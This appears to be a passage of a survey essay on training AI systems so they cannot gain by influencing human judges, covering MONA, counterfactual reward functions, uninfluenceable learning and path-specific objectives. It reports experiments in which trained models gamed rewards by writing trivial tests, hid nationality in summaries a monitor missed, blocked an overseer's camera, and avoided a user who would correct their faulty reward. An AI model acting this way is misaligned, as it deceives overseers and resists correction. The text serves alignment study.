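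Suppose an assistant coaches a user in January and the user answers a survey in March. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the assistant for the coaching if the March answer is higher. Under MONA, the reward for coaching is only the overseer's forecast, made in January, of how well it will turn out. By the control-incentive criterion, a MONA system therefore has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It can still gain by making the overseer think its present action will turn out well, because the overseer rates the action the system takes, which isn't the case under decoupled approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy within a single reply.

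In one experiment with MONA, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward by passing those tests. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests. Writing weak tests is similar to coaching, because the system's first action sets the standard for its later score.

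In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on its own summaries. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor did not detect. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this.

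The researchers then based approval on an outcome instead of the overseer's judgement of each summary. A separate, fixed model made a loan decision from the summary, and approval depended on how successful that decision was. The model being trained learned to signal nationality again, even though its training was still myopic. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences.

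Poor forecasts of wellbeing are difficult to correct. If users underrate help with sleep, showing them how earlier users fared could correct this, but the evidence is usually those users' later reports, which coaching may have inflated. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated outcomes of a model's replies. For very capable systems, Farquhar and colleagues consider it safer to rely on raters' foresight and reduce sycophancy by other methods.

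The developer also has to ask forecasters to predict wellbeing itself rather than the user's later report of it. If asked how the user will answer in six months, a good forecaster will predict 7.0 after coaching and 6.5 after help, and the system will learn to coach. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar failure in which traders in a prediction market notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. However, nobody can directly check a forecast of wellbeing, and scoring forecasters against later reports would teach them to rate successful coaching highly.

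Random errors may matter less than shared ones. In a third experiment, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could score twice by first blocking a camera with another box. Adding noise to the approval made the fully myopic agent perform the task less reliably, but agents that planned somewhat further ahead could still do well without blocking the camera. Users' mistakes about what will improve their lives probably aren't random, though. If most people overrate the same kind of advice, collecting more ratings won't cancel the error.

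An overseer can also fail to approve good actions. A system trained with MONA is unlikely to learn a strategy whose benefits its overseer can't foresee. If a routine sounded dull but would greatly improve people's lives, rewards based on forecasts might never favor it, though rewards based on honest reports could. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

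### When a model supplies the approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world to test approval that is imperfect because a model has learned it from data. In the original researchers' data, agents with ordinary training cheated by blocking the camera in 91.5% of cases. Agents trained by MONA with perfect approval never cheated, and performed the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it performed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

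As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. This agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most results come from single runs. Longer training might make the agent competent or teach it to block the camera.

Heath's classifiers also learned from examples of both intended behaviour and cheating. That is possible in a grid world, where anyone can see whether a box is in front of the camera. A developer training a similar model to approve of help and disapprove of coaching would need examples of each, but couldn't identify them from users' reports alone.

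## Can the standard of judgement be put out of the system's reach?

Decoupled approval can fail when coaching changes how users judge coaching, because users still give their ratings after the system has influenced them. A developer could instead judge the system's results by a standard the system can't change. Researchers have proposed using the standard a person has today, the one they truly hold, or the one they would have had if the system had followed some harmless policy.

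A standard here is a rule for judging how good a life is, given the facts about it. It is one part of the reporting process (Z). In the worked example, we can treat the 0.9 that coaching adds as a change in the user's standard.

### Judging the future by today's standard

In reinforcement learning, the standard is the reward function. If that function can change, an ordinary system's reward at each step comes from the version in force at that step, so the system can gain by bringing about a more generous one. Under current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function), the system predicts each plan's results and scores them all with the current version. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

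Let S(t) be the state of the world at time t, and Θ(t) the version of the reward function in force then. A system choosing an action at time k maximises one of these sums over future times:

ordinary system: Σ R(S(t); Θ(t))

current-RF system: Σ R(S(t); Θ(k))

A current-RF system will still switch to a new reward function when it receives one, so it may later undo its own work. How it treats such changes depends on whether it takes the switch into account when planning.

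Suppose that by a user's present standard, a promotion would improve their life by 1.0 and more time with their family by 0.2. A talk with their sister would reverse these values. Next month, the assistant will work towards whichever goal the user then values more. If it takes this into account when planning, it expects the talk to lead to family time, worth 0.2 by today's standard, instead of a promotion worth 1.0. It can therefore gain 0.8 by keeping the user away from their sister. Everitt and colleagues call this design "TI-considering" (TI stands for time-inconsistency). An assistant built this way has an incentive to preserve its present standard.

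A "TI-ignoring" system plans as if it would keep using today's standard whatever happened. Its plan is to pursue the promotion with or without the talk, so it gains nothing by preventing the talk. If the user changes their mind, it adopts the new standard next month.

In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. The TI-considering agent avoids the user who would correct the fault, and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor alters the function, and ends up collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

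The result for TI-ignoring systems assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the system's actions. That is plausible for a program on a secure computer but false for a standard in someone's head, because a user who cares more about promotion will work harder for it. The developer could protect a copy of the user's standard by writing it into a program. But the user's ambitions would then be part of the world that the assistant acts on, and the assistant could gain by making an ambitious person more ambitious.

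*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adapts an example from Parfit to show how badly relying on a person's initial standard can go. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. An assistant that judges everything by his initial standard will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he comes to wish it hadn't.

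Keeping the initial standard can also entrench a bad one. In another of their examples, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because by then the chatbot may have strengthened the views he started with.

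### Inferring the standard a person truly holds

A system could instead treat the person's true standard as a hidden fact and use their reports as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The system can't change the hidden standard, so under assumptions similar to those for current-RF optimization, its only reason to influence the reports is to make them more informative. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

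P(standard | reports) ∝ P(reports | standard) × P(standard)

The last term is what the system believed beforehand. The term before it, the likelihood, is a model of how reports arise, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Suppose the system thinks coaching improves a user's life by either 0.1 or 1.0, measured by the user's true standard. It coaches the user, who then reports 7.0.

| Model of how reports arise | Expected report if the gain is 0.1 | Expected report if the gain is 1.0 | Gain inferred from 7.0 |
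|---|---|---|---|
| Answers match wellbeing | 6.1 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Coaching adds 0.9 to the answer | 7.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

A system with the correct model concludes that coaching is nearly useless and helps instead, while a system with the wrong model concludes from the same report that coaching is excellent. The second system would keep coaching because it had misread the answers, not because it was trying to inflate them.

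The system can't learn which model is right from more reports, because nobody ever observes the true standard or the wellbeing it implies. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify the likelihood. One suggestion is to assume that people act roughly rationally, choosing better options more often than worse ones, but this assumption doesn't describe answers the system has tampered with.

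The problem also arises for systems that infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents the reasoning and bias that turn wants into actions. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who reports 7 may be contented and answering honestly, or miserable and reading the scale upside down. The proof assumes that the system already knows how the person would act in every situation, so further observation can't help.

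Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this ambiguity can't be resolved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. If a person's behaviour can be explained as pursuing certain goals fairly competently, it can also be explained as pursuing the opposite goals in reverse, and the second explanation takes only a slightly longer computer program to describe. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, for example that the person wants nothing and just happens to act as they do. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

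The system therefore needs assumptions that go beyond the data, though these can be ordinary. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's irrationality and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. But common sense about how people normally answer a survey is less reliable when those people have spent months talking to an assistant that affects their answers.

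### A child asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines when a learner has no control over the standard it learns. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the reward function for their career. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if the child should be a banker, while becoming a doctor earns 1 if the child should be a doctor, so banking is the easier route to reward. Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

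| Learning process | What the parents would say | What the child controls |
|---|---|---|
| Riggable | The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this | Which career they end up with |
| Unriggable but influenceable | Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Which parent decides, but not the odds of either career |
| Uninfluenceable | Both would give the same answer, which the child doesn't know | Only whether they find out the answer |

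In the riggable case, the child picks a career by picking which parent to ask, so asking barely counts as learning. In the unriggable case, asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each career, so the child can't make banking more likely. But if the parents would give different answers, the child's choice of parent still determines the career. In the uninfluenceable case, a fact about the family already settles the right career before the child asks.

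The formal definitions use the history h, a complete record of the learner's actions and observations. After each history, the learning process gives every reward function R a probability, P(R | h), and the average reward function is

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R

The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h), from any point onwards, is the same whatever policy the learner follows. It is uninfluenceable if

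P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments, μ. The environment fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history only helps the learner work out which environment it is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same average reward function after every history and the same probabilities for all observations. A learner's best policy depends only on those averages, so the two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

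The matching process can be artificial. In the example of the parents who answer independently, B is the banker's reward function and D is the doctor's. If both parents would say banker, the constructed reward function is 1.5B − 0.5D, which no parent recommended. If they would disagree, it is 0.5B + 0.5D. When the mother says banker, these two cases are equally likely and average to exactly B, as required.

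The theorem therefore doesn't make unriggable learning safe. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that a white victory is rewarded stays at 50%, so the process is unriggable. The program can still expect more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

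An assistant could do something similar. Suppose half of its users have good jobs but no friends, and care most about friends, while the other half have good friends but are doing badly at work, and care most about work. Before learning which group a new user belongs to, the assistant could teach them to care most about whatever they already have. Half of users would still care most about friends, but everyone would report a better life. A developer who checked only the average standard wouldn't notice the change.

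Riggable processes are worse, because a learner can then knowingly choose an action that is bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that in the riggable case, asking the mother loses the child 1 point. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get from asking the father, even though that loss lowers the score whether the child is judged as a banker or as a doctor. A wellbeing assistant rewarded by whatever standard the user ends up with is in the same position.

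### What the envelope would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If a system is told to maximise a reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now, it can gain by writing the function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the system on, it can still tamper with the real envelope, but this doesn't change which function it has to maximise.

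In general, the designer chooses a default policy, and the system uses the reward function that the learning process would have produced if the system had followed that policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a counterfactual reward function and want the default to be a safe policy that influences the user's feedback as little as possible. The system may act quite differently from the default policy, which it uses only to work out which reward function to apply.

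Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a small grid based on the parents example. An agent can walk north to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or south to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The father stands next to the starting square, and the mother is two squares away on the other side. A standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it reaches first, and weights the two careers equally if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the answer she would give counts as correct even if the agent never visits her.

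In the table, the nominal reward is what an agent expects by its own standard, and the true reward is what it earns by the mother's standard.

| Parents' answers | Agent | Best policy | Nominal reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Standard | Ask the mother, then fetch the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Counterfactual | Fetch the money | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Standard | Ask nobody and fetch the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
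| | Counterfactual | Fetch the stethoscope | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | Standard | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| | Counterfactual | Ask the mother and follow her answer | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Even when the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent walks over to ask her, because its reward function changes only when she actually answers, not when the agent knows what she would say. Asking gives the agent no new information and lowers its reward by 0.4.

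When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent avoids them. Their answer would leave it with the less rewarding career, so it does better by its own standard if it stays undecided and takes the money, for a reward of half of 10 minus 0.1. A wellbeing assistant might likewise avoid asking whether a user minds being alone if it expected the answer to make its task harder.

In the last case, the learning is unriggable, and the standard agent asks the father only because he is nearer. Its expected reward is 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and when they do, it fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3. Averaged over all four combinations of answers, its true reward is 2.45.

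These results illustrate the definitions but aren't evidence about real assistants. The agents knew the probabilities of the parents' answers, and the reward functions used error-free readings of the agent's position. The setup also stipulates that the mother's answer is the correct one. An uninfluenceable standard can still be wrong, because it depends on the choice of default policy. If that policy had been to visit the father, his answer would have counted as correct.

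### A counterfactual report or a counterfactual standard?

A developer who wanted a reward that the assistant couldn't influence might easily misapply this idea by using the report the user would have given without the assistant. In the worked example, that report is 6 whatever the assistant does. Coaching no longer raises the reward, but neither does helping, so the reward provides no training signal.

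The developer should take only the standard from the world without the assistant and apply it to the life the user actually has.

| Action | Actual report | Report without the system | Standard without the system, applied to the actual life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Help | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Coach | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Only the last column rewards improvement without rewarding influence on the answer. It shows the imagined report, and the system's credit is that report minus the baseline of 6. The envelope must therefore contain a rule for judging lives rather than a score, because a score would already be a judgement of the life the user would have had without the assistant.

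The counterfactual report can still serve as the baseline to subtract, but subtracting it from the actual report would leave coaching ahead of help.

A counterfactual standard seems to need less guesswork than a true one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system can learn to predict it from data if people's standards develop in a stable way that works the same with and without the system's influence. For instance, a developer could ask similar people who have never used the assistant to rate accurate descriptions of users' lives. Coaching wouldn't have affected these raters' standards, but they might not share a particular user's priorities, and the developer would need descriptions that the assistant hadn't influenced. Protecting the standard also doesn't supply the facts about how a user's life is going, which usually can't be observed as plainly as the agent's position in the grid.

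### When people really change their minds

A protected standard also gives no weight to good changes that the system brings about. Suppose an assistant gives someone sound reasons to care less about status, and they agree after long reflection. If they wouldn't have reached this view without the assistant, the counterfactual standard will still count status as much as before. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may ignore a user's genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. A system that uses direct learning can also ignore genuine corrections if its model wrongly treats them as uninformative.

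Carroll and colleagues raise a similar objection to judging people's lives by the standards they would have developed without the AI. Using those standards is better than keeping the initial one, because Charlie could outgrow his unhealthy patterns of thought. But it abandons the goal of helping people improve their standards beyond what would have happened anyway, which is often the purpose of therapy or education. On a simple life-satisfaction theory, it would also leave out real gains in wellbeing that come from adopting a new standard.

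It also doesn't remove every reason to influence people. Derek would still want to be a poet if the assistant left him alone, so the counterfactual standard also favours making him one, even though he ends up hating it. Although the assistant can't choose the standard used to judge its work, it can change Derek's attitudes as a side effect of meeting that standard.

Accepting only the good changes would require a way to recognise them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across sessions. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They did so more often when they found the choice harder. Some seemed to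 simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow changes in a person's choices that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or wandering attention, but that it is hard to tell which is which from the choices alone. Their participants were making moral decisions, not rating their lives. Because no AI was trying to influence them, the instability is also a problem for the counterfactual approach. Even without the assistant, a user might apply one standard on Monday and another on Thursday, so the developer would have to average several standards or choose one.

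Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing only policies that do at least as well as inaction by every standard the person could come to hold. This would protect people from changes that some version of themselves would regret. But if those standards conflict sharply, doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies. Each of the eight objectives they compare either allows some undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be practical.

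### Questions, defaults and corrections

An uninfluenceable learner can't gain by changing the answer, but it may gain by learning it sooner. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system might forcefully interrogate a user about their preferences. A wellbeing assistant might do something milder that could still be unpleasant, such as asking probing questions every day or pressing for details of a user's marriage. The developer could penalize each question, as the grid penalizes each turn, or limit what the assistant may ask. But an assistant that asks too little will act on a mistaken understanding of people's priorities.

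Choosing a default policy is harder for a real assistant than for an agent in a grid. "No assistant" might mean that the user talks to a friend, uses a rival product or talks to nobody, and each could lead to a different standard. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form their preferences through interaction with tools, media and other people, and that even asking about a preference helps shape it. If so, no default policy can reveal a standard free of outside influence.

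Advertising and relatives will have shaped the counterfactual standard, but it can still remove the incentive to coach, since the assistant can't gain by changing what they would have done in its absence. The objection does count against treating the default as neutral, because two developers with equally reasonable defaults could reward different actions.

Whichever default they choose, developers would have to decide a great deal before training begins. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, since the system could influence the people who make the changes. But a process that nobody can modify may preserve a mistake. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the system learn in an uninfluenceable way but plan as if nobody will ever change its learning process. It then has no reason to resist such a change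 or to bring one about. If the learning goes wrong, the developer can replace the process with one that keeps the current reward function.

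## Can a system be credited only for what reaches the report through wellbeing?

A user's standard of judgement is only one part of the reporting process (Z). Users might also answer more generously because they are fond of the assistant, or because it mentioned good news that morning. Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed three years before MONA, could cover all of Z. Under these objectives, the developer scores each action by the report it would lead to if Z had developed as it would under a harmless default.

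### Holding the reporting process still

In the worked example, the default is to do nothing, which leaves Z at 0. Help then scores 6.5 and coaching 6.1, as under the counterfactual standard, so the system will help.

An action can affect a user for months, so its score also depends on what the system does later. Farquhar and colleagues assume that the system will keep following its current policy. They then calculate the action's consequences with Z set at every step to the value it would have under the default. In the causal influence diagram, this deletes the arrows into Z from the action and from everything else the action changes. No directed path then runs from the action through Z to the reward, so the system can have no instrumental control incentive over Z, however powerful coaching becomes. If an upgraded assistant could add 3 points through Z, coaching would still score 6.1.

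Judging people by today's standard can still reward an assistant for making an ambitious person more ambitious. A path-specific objective also removes this reward, because the developer calculates the person's later life as if their ambition had developed as it would under the default.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had already suggested something similar for recommenders, which would choose posts by the clicks a user would give if the posts hadn't changed the user's opinions. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a forum post about this design, gives an example. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user leaves as soon as one doesn't interest them. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but if they do, they become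 so keen on pandas that they click on all the rest.

Five panda posts therefore get 2.0 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so a recommender that maximises actual clicks will show pandas. A recommender that ignores the change of opinion predicts only 0.66 clicks from the pandas, so it shows cats instead.

### Delicate and stable

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call delicate parts of the world, which are both subtle and manipulable. Something is manipulable if deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm. It is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for, which can happen for several reasons:

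- There may be no ethical ranking of its possible values, as with political views.
- There may be a ranking that the designers can't be trusted to describe.
- The system may be able to alter the mechanism that enforces the reward.
- The law may forbid deliberate influence, as with the market price of an asset.
- The designers may want to leave the matter to someone else, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

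The reporting process fits this description well. Nobody can say which understanding of an 8 is right, and a system can exploit whichever one a user has.

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to sway them in many directions.

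People's answers to wellbeing questions seem less stable. Gallup's political questions moved the average answer by 0.6, though nobody designed them to. A brief shift like this is fairly harmless if the score leaves it out, but a lasting change could be worse. An assistant that always gives cautious advice might gradually teach a user to expect little from life, even though it gains nothing from this. One such case would show that the reporting process is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that something is stable.

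A system with no incentive to change Z also has no incentive to leave it alone. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) often prefer such a system to one that tries to preserve people's preferences, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear good arguments. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the broader term "impact incentive" for a system's tendency to influence something either as a means to its goal or as a side effect. Path-specific objectives remove only the influence that is a means to the goal.

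Kanwal and Tran would limit the influence itself. They compare how a person's preferences are expected to develop under the system's policy and under a reference policy, then cap both the total difference over a period and the shift in any single step. In the worked example, a cap of 0.5 on changes in Z would rule out coaching, which changes Z by 0.9. But the cap would also rule out equally large changes that benefit the user, and the developer would have to measure Z to enforce it.

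### What would Z have been?

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of estimating Z under the default. A policy baseline simulates how Z would develop if the system followed a trustworthy default policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the user. A state baseline uses a rule for how Z usually changes. A fixed baseline keeps Z at the value it has when the system decides, which is reasonable if Z would change little anyway.

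In the worked example, the choice of baseline doesn't affect which action scores highest, because every action gets the same Z added to its score. The choice can matter when Z includes a person's priorities. Suppose a user is expecting their first child, and their report is a weighted average of how work and family life are going. The assistant can improve either by one point, but only after the child is born. The weights under each baseline might be as follows.

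| Baseline | Source of the weights | Score for improving work | Score for improving family life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The user's priorities today | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| State | How new parents' priorities usually change | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Policy | A simulation of this user with an assistant that only answers factual questions | +0.3 | +0.7 |

The fixed baseline leads the assistant to work on the user's career, and the other two lead it to work on family life.

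Whichever baseline the developer chooses must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. If the developer measured a user's standard after each conversation and used it to score that conversation, the system could again raise its score by coaching the user.

### Earlier proposals as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues show that several other designs amount to choosing a baseline for something delicate.

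| Proposal | Value used in place of the one the action would produce |
|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The result of another action, drawn from the system's own policy |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function that would exist under a default policy |
| Current-RF optimization | The reward function in force today |
| Frozen preference model | A model of the user's preferences, learned once and never updated |
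| Context swapping | The state of another copy of the environment |

This comparison helps explain why decoupled approval can fail when coaching raises its own rating in particular. Decoupled approval uses the system's own behaviour as the baseline, so the baseline reflects coaching more as the system coaches more often. That is why coaching's average rating rose with the share of users coached. Using a fixed default policy that never coached anyone as the baseline would have kept the rating at 0.1.

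*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalises an idea of Chris Olah's and shows that such a circular baseline can give strange results. In one example, an AI has four options, but only two affect the result. It can make 10 paperclips, which leads someone to press its shutdown button, or it can shut down immediately. If nobody presses the button, each paperclip is worth 1 point. If somebody does, shutting down immediately is worth 10 points and paperclips are worth nothing.

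The AI treats the state of the button as given, although its own behaviour affects whether the button is pressed. If it plans to make paperclips, someone will press the button, so shutting down looks better. But if it plans to shut down, nobody will press the button, so making paperclips looks better. Its only consistent plan is to choose between the two with equal probability. Setting the default in advance avoids this circularity.

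Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which several learners take turns in several copies of an environment, so each one moves on before it can benefit from the changes it has caused. Similarly, a developer could give users a different assistant every month. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this only weakens the incentive to cause such changes, because each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced. The copies also become less alike over time as different learners change them.

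MONA limits which effects are credited by when they occur instead of by which variable they pass through, so an assistant trained with MONA could still gain by coaching a user who rates the conversation immediately. A path-specific objective would remove that gain and still let the assistant plan for the long term.

### A shortcut to ice cream

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two simulations. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person stands on the short path, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate part of the world.

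| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward of 1, and the episode ends | Reward of 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river; no reward | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short way, for a reward of 10. If the designers had subtracted 11 for barging, its total reward would have been −1. An agent with a path-specific objective and a fixed baseline evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path. Barging gains nothing under that assumption, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

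The researchers also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately took the short way because the person was already in the river. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging. Farquhar and colleagues think adapting like this is often desirable.

A fixed baseline could be a problem for a wellbeing assistant. If the assistant's advice happened to lower a user's ambitions, the baseline would take the lower ambitions as given at the next decision. The assistant might pursue easier goals that the user would once have found disappointing.

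### Recommendations and drifting tastes

The second test used a simulation from Krueger and colleagues in which recommenders choose articles for users, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click become more loyal and return more often. The simulation also assumes that users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Recommenders learn from clicks, and every 10 steps, copies of the best ones replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

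They tried all three baselines. The fixed baseline used people's initial interests, and the policy baseline used the interests people would have had if the recommendations had been random. The state baseline assumed that each person's interest in their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

In 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three slowed the drift in users' interests, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. The recommenders remained about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as under ordinary training, as intended. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

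Interests kept drifting under every method. An accurate recommender often shows people the same topics, which makes them more interested in those topics even if the recommender isn't rewarded for the change. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The simulation is unstable by design, so we can't use it to estimate how much real tastes would change, but it shows that removing an incentive doesn't always prevent drift.

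The researchers applied the path-specific score when choosing which recommenders to copy. That choice can reward influence that ordinary training doesn't. Krueger and colleagues tested learners on a task where a deliberately bad prediction now would make later predictions easier. Ordinary training didn't teach them to do this, but repeatedly copying the best performers often did. Similarly, suppose a developer trained several assistants on path-specific scores but released the one with the highest wellbeing reports. If one of them happened to coach its users, the developer would probably choose that one.

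### What the developer would have to know

Farquhar and colleagues could calculate users' interests under each baseline because they controlled the simulation. Experiments with real people generally can't provide these figures beyond a single time step. For example, next month's wellbeing can affect a later report by improving the person's later life, which should count, and by changing how they use the scale, which shouldn't. The score must therefore use next month's wellbeing under the action for the first effect and under the default for the second, but no user experiences both.

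Even for a single step, the developer would need to know the user's wellbeing, which nobody observes. The proof that the incentive disappears also assumes the score uses wellbeing itself. Suppose a developer instead estimates wellbeing from how contented people sound in conversation. Coached users may sound more contented, so a path now runs from the action through Z and the estimate to the reward. If the estimate for coached users is above 6.5 instead of the true 6.1, the system will coach.

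Armstrong and Gorman describe another way the estimate can go wrong. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and makes money when they buy weapons. A sword and a more expensive mace are equally good, but a player who loses to someone with the mace comes to overrate it and also learns how to use it. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers ask what each player would buy if they had learned to use the mace but their opinion of the weapons hadn't changed.

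The system's data probably include no such player, and they fit two explanations equally well: people buy the mace because they overrate it, or because they know how to use it. If the system adopts the second, it will predict that players will buy the mace anyway, and it will keep matching them with opponents who have one.

The same could happen with a wellbeing assistant. If all coached users started keeping a gratitude diary, and the developer's model attributed the whole rise in their answers to the diary, coaching would receive the full credit of 1.0, although 0.9 of it came through Z.

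In the comments on the post, one of the researchers behind the control-incentive definition agreed that removing the incentive doesn't protect a variable from side effects. They had added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Another reply argued that the problem was worse, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating people. This is a fair criticism of using the method with a model learned from data. The proof still holds, but only if the model is correct.

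Carey and colleagues suggested learning how people respond by showing each user only one post, so that no earlier post could have changed their opinions. The commenter with the panda example replied that this would leave much less data to learn from. A wellbeing assistant would have another problem, because one conversation is rarely long enough to improve someone's life.

### When changing Z changes a life

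Holding Z at its default also removes any effect that Z has on later wellbeing. For example, someone who comes to expect more from life may leave a bad job. The assistant would get no credit for this improvement, and no penalty for harm caused in the same way.

A hypothetical third action in the worked example is a course in contentment. It helps users relax, which raises their wellbeing by 0.7, but it also teaches them to complain less. Some then put off seeing a doctor, which lowers average wellbeing by 0.6 and leaves users at 6.1 on average. But if Z had stayed at its default, nobody would have put off seeing a doctor, so the course scores 6.7 and the system prefers the course over help.

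A developer could instead remove only the direct effect of Z on the report and keep its effect on wellbeing. The course would then score 6.1, which is correct. But the system would again have an incentive to influence Z, this time to improve people's lives. It might make users more ambitious, even if they would not have agreed to the change, because ambitious people tend to do better at work. The developer has to choose between ignoring Z's effect on wellbeing and giving the system a reason to change people's standards.

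Some help works mainly by influencing how people think. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows why this matters by testing path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first game, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice and wants to attack only a weak player. With ordinary training, the player learned to defend even when weak, which deceived the opponent. When the researchers removed the influence of the player's choice on the opponent during training, the player learned the honest policy of retreating when weak.

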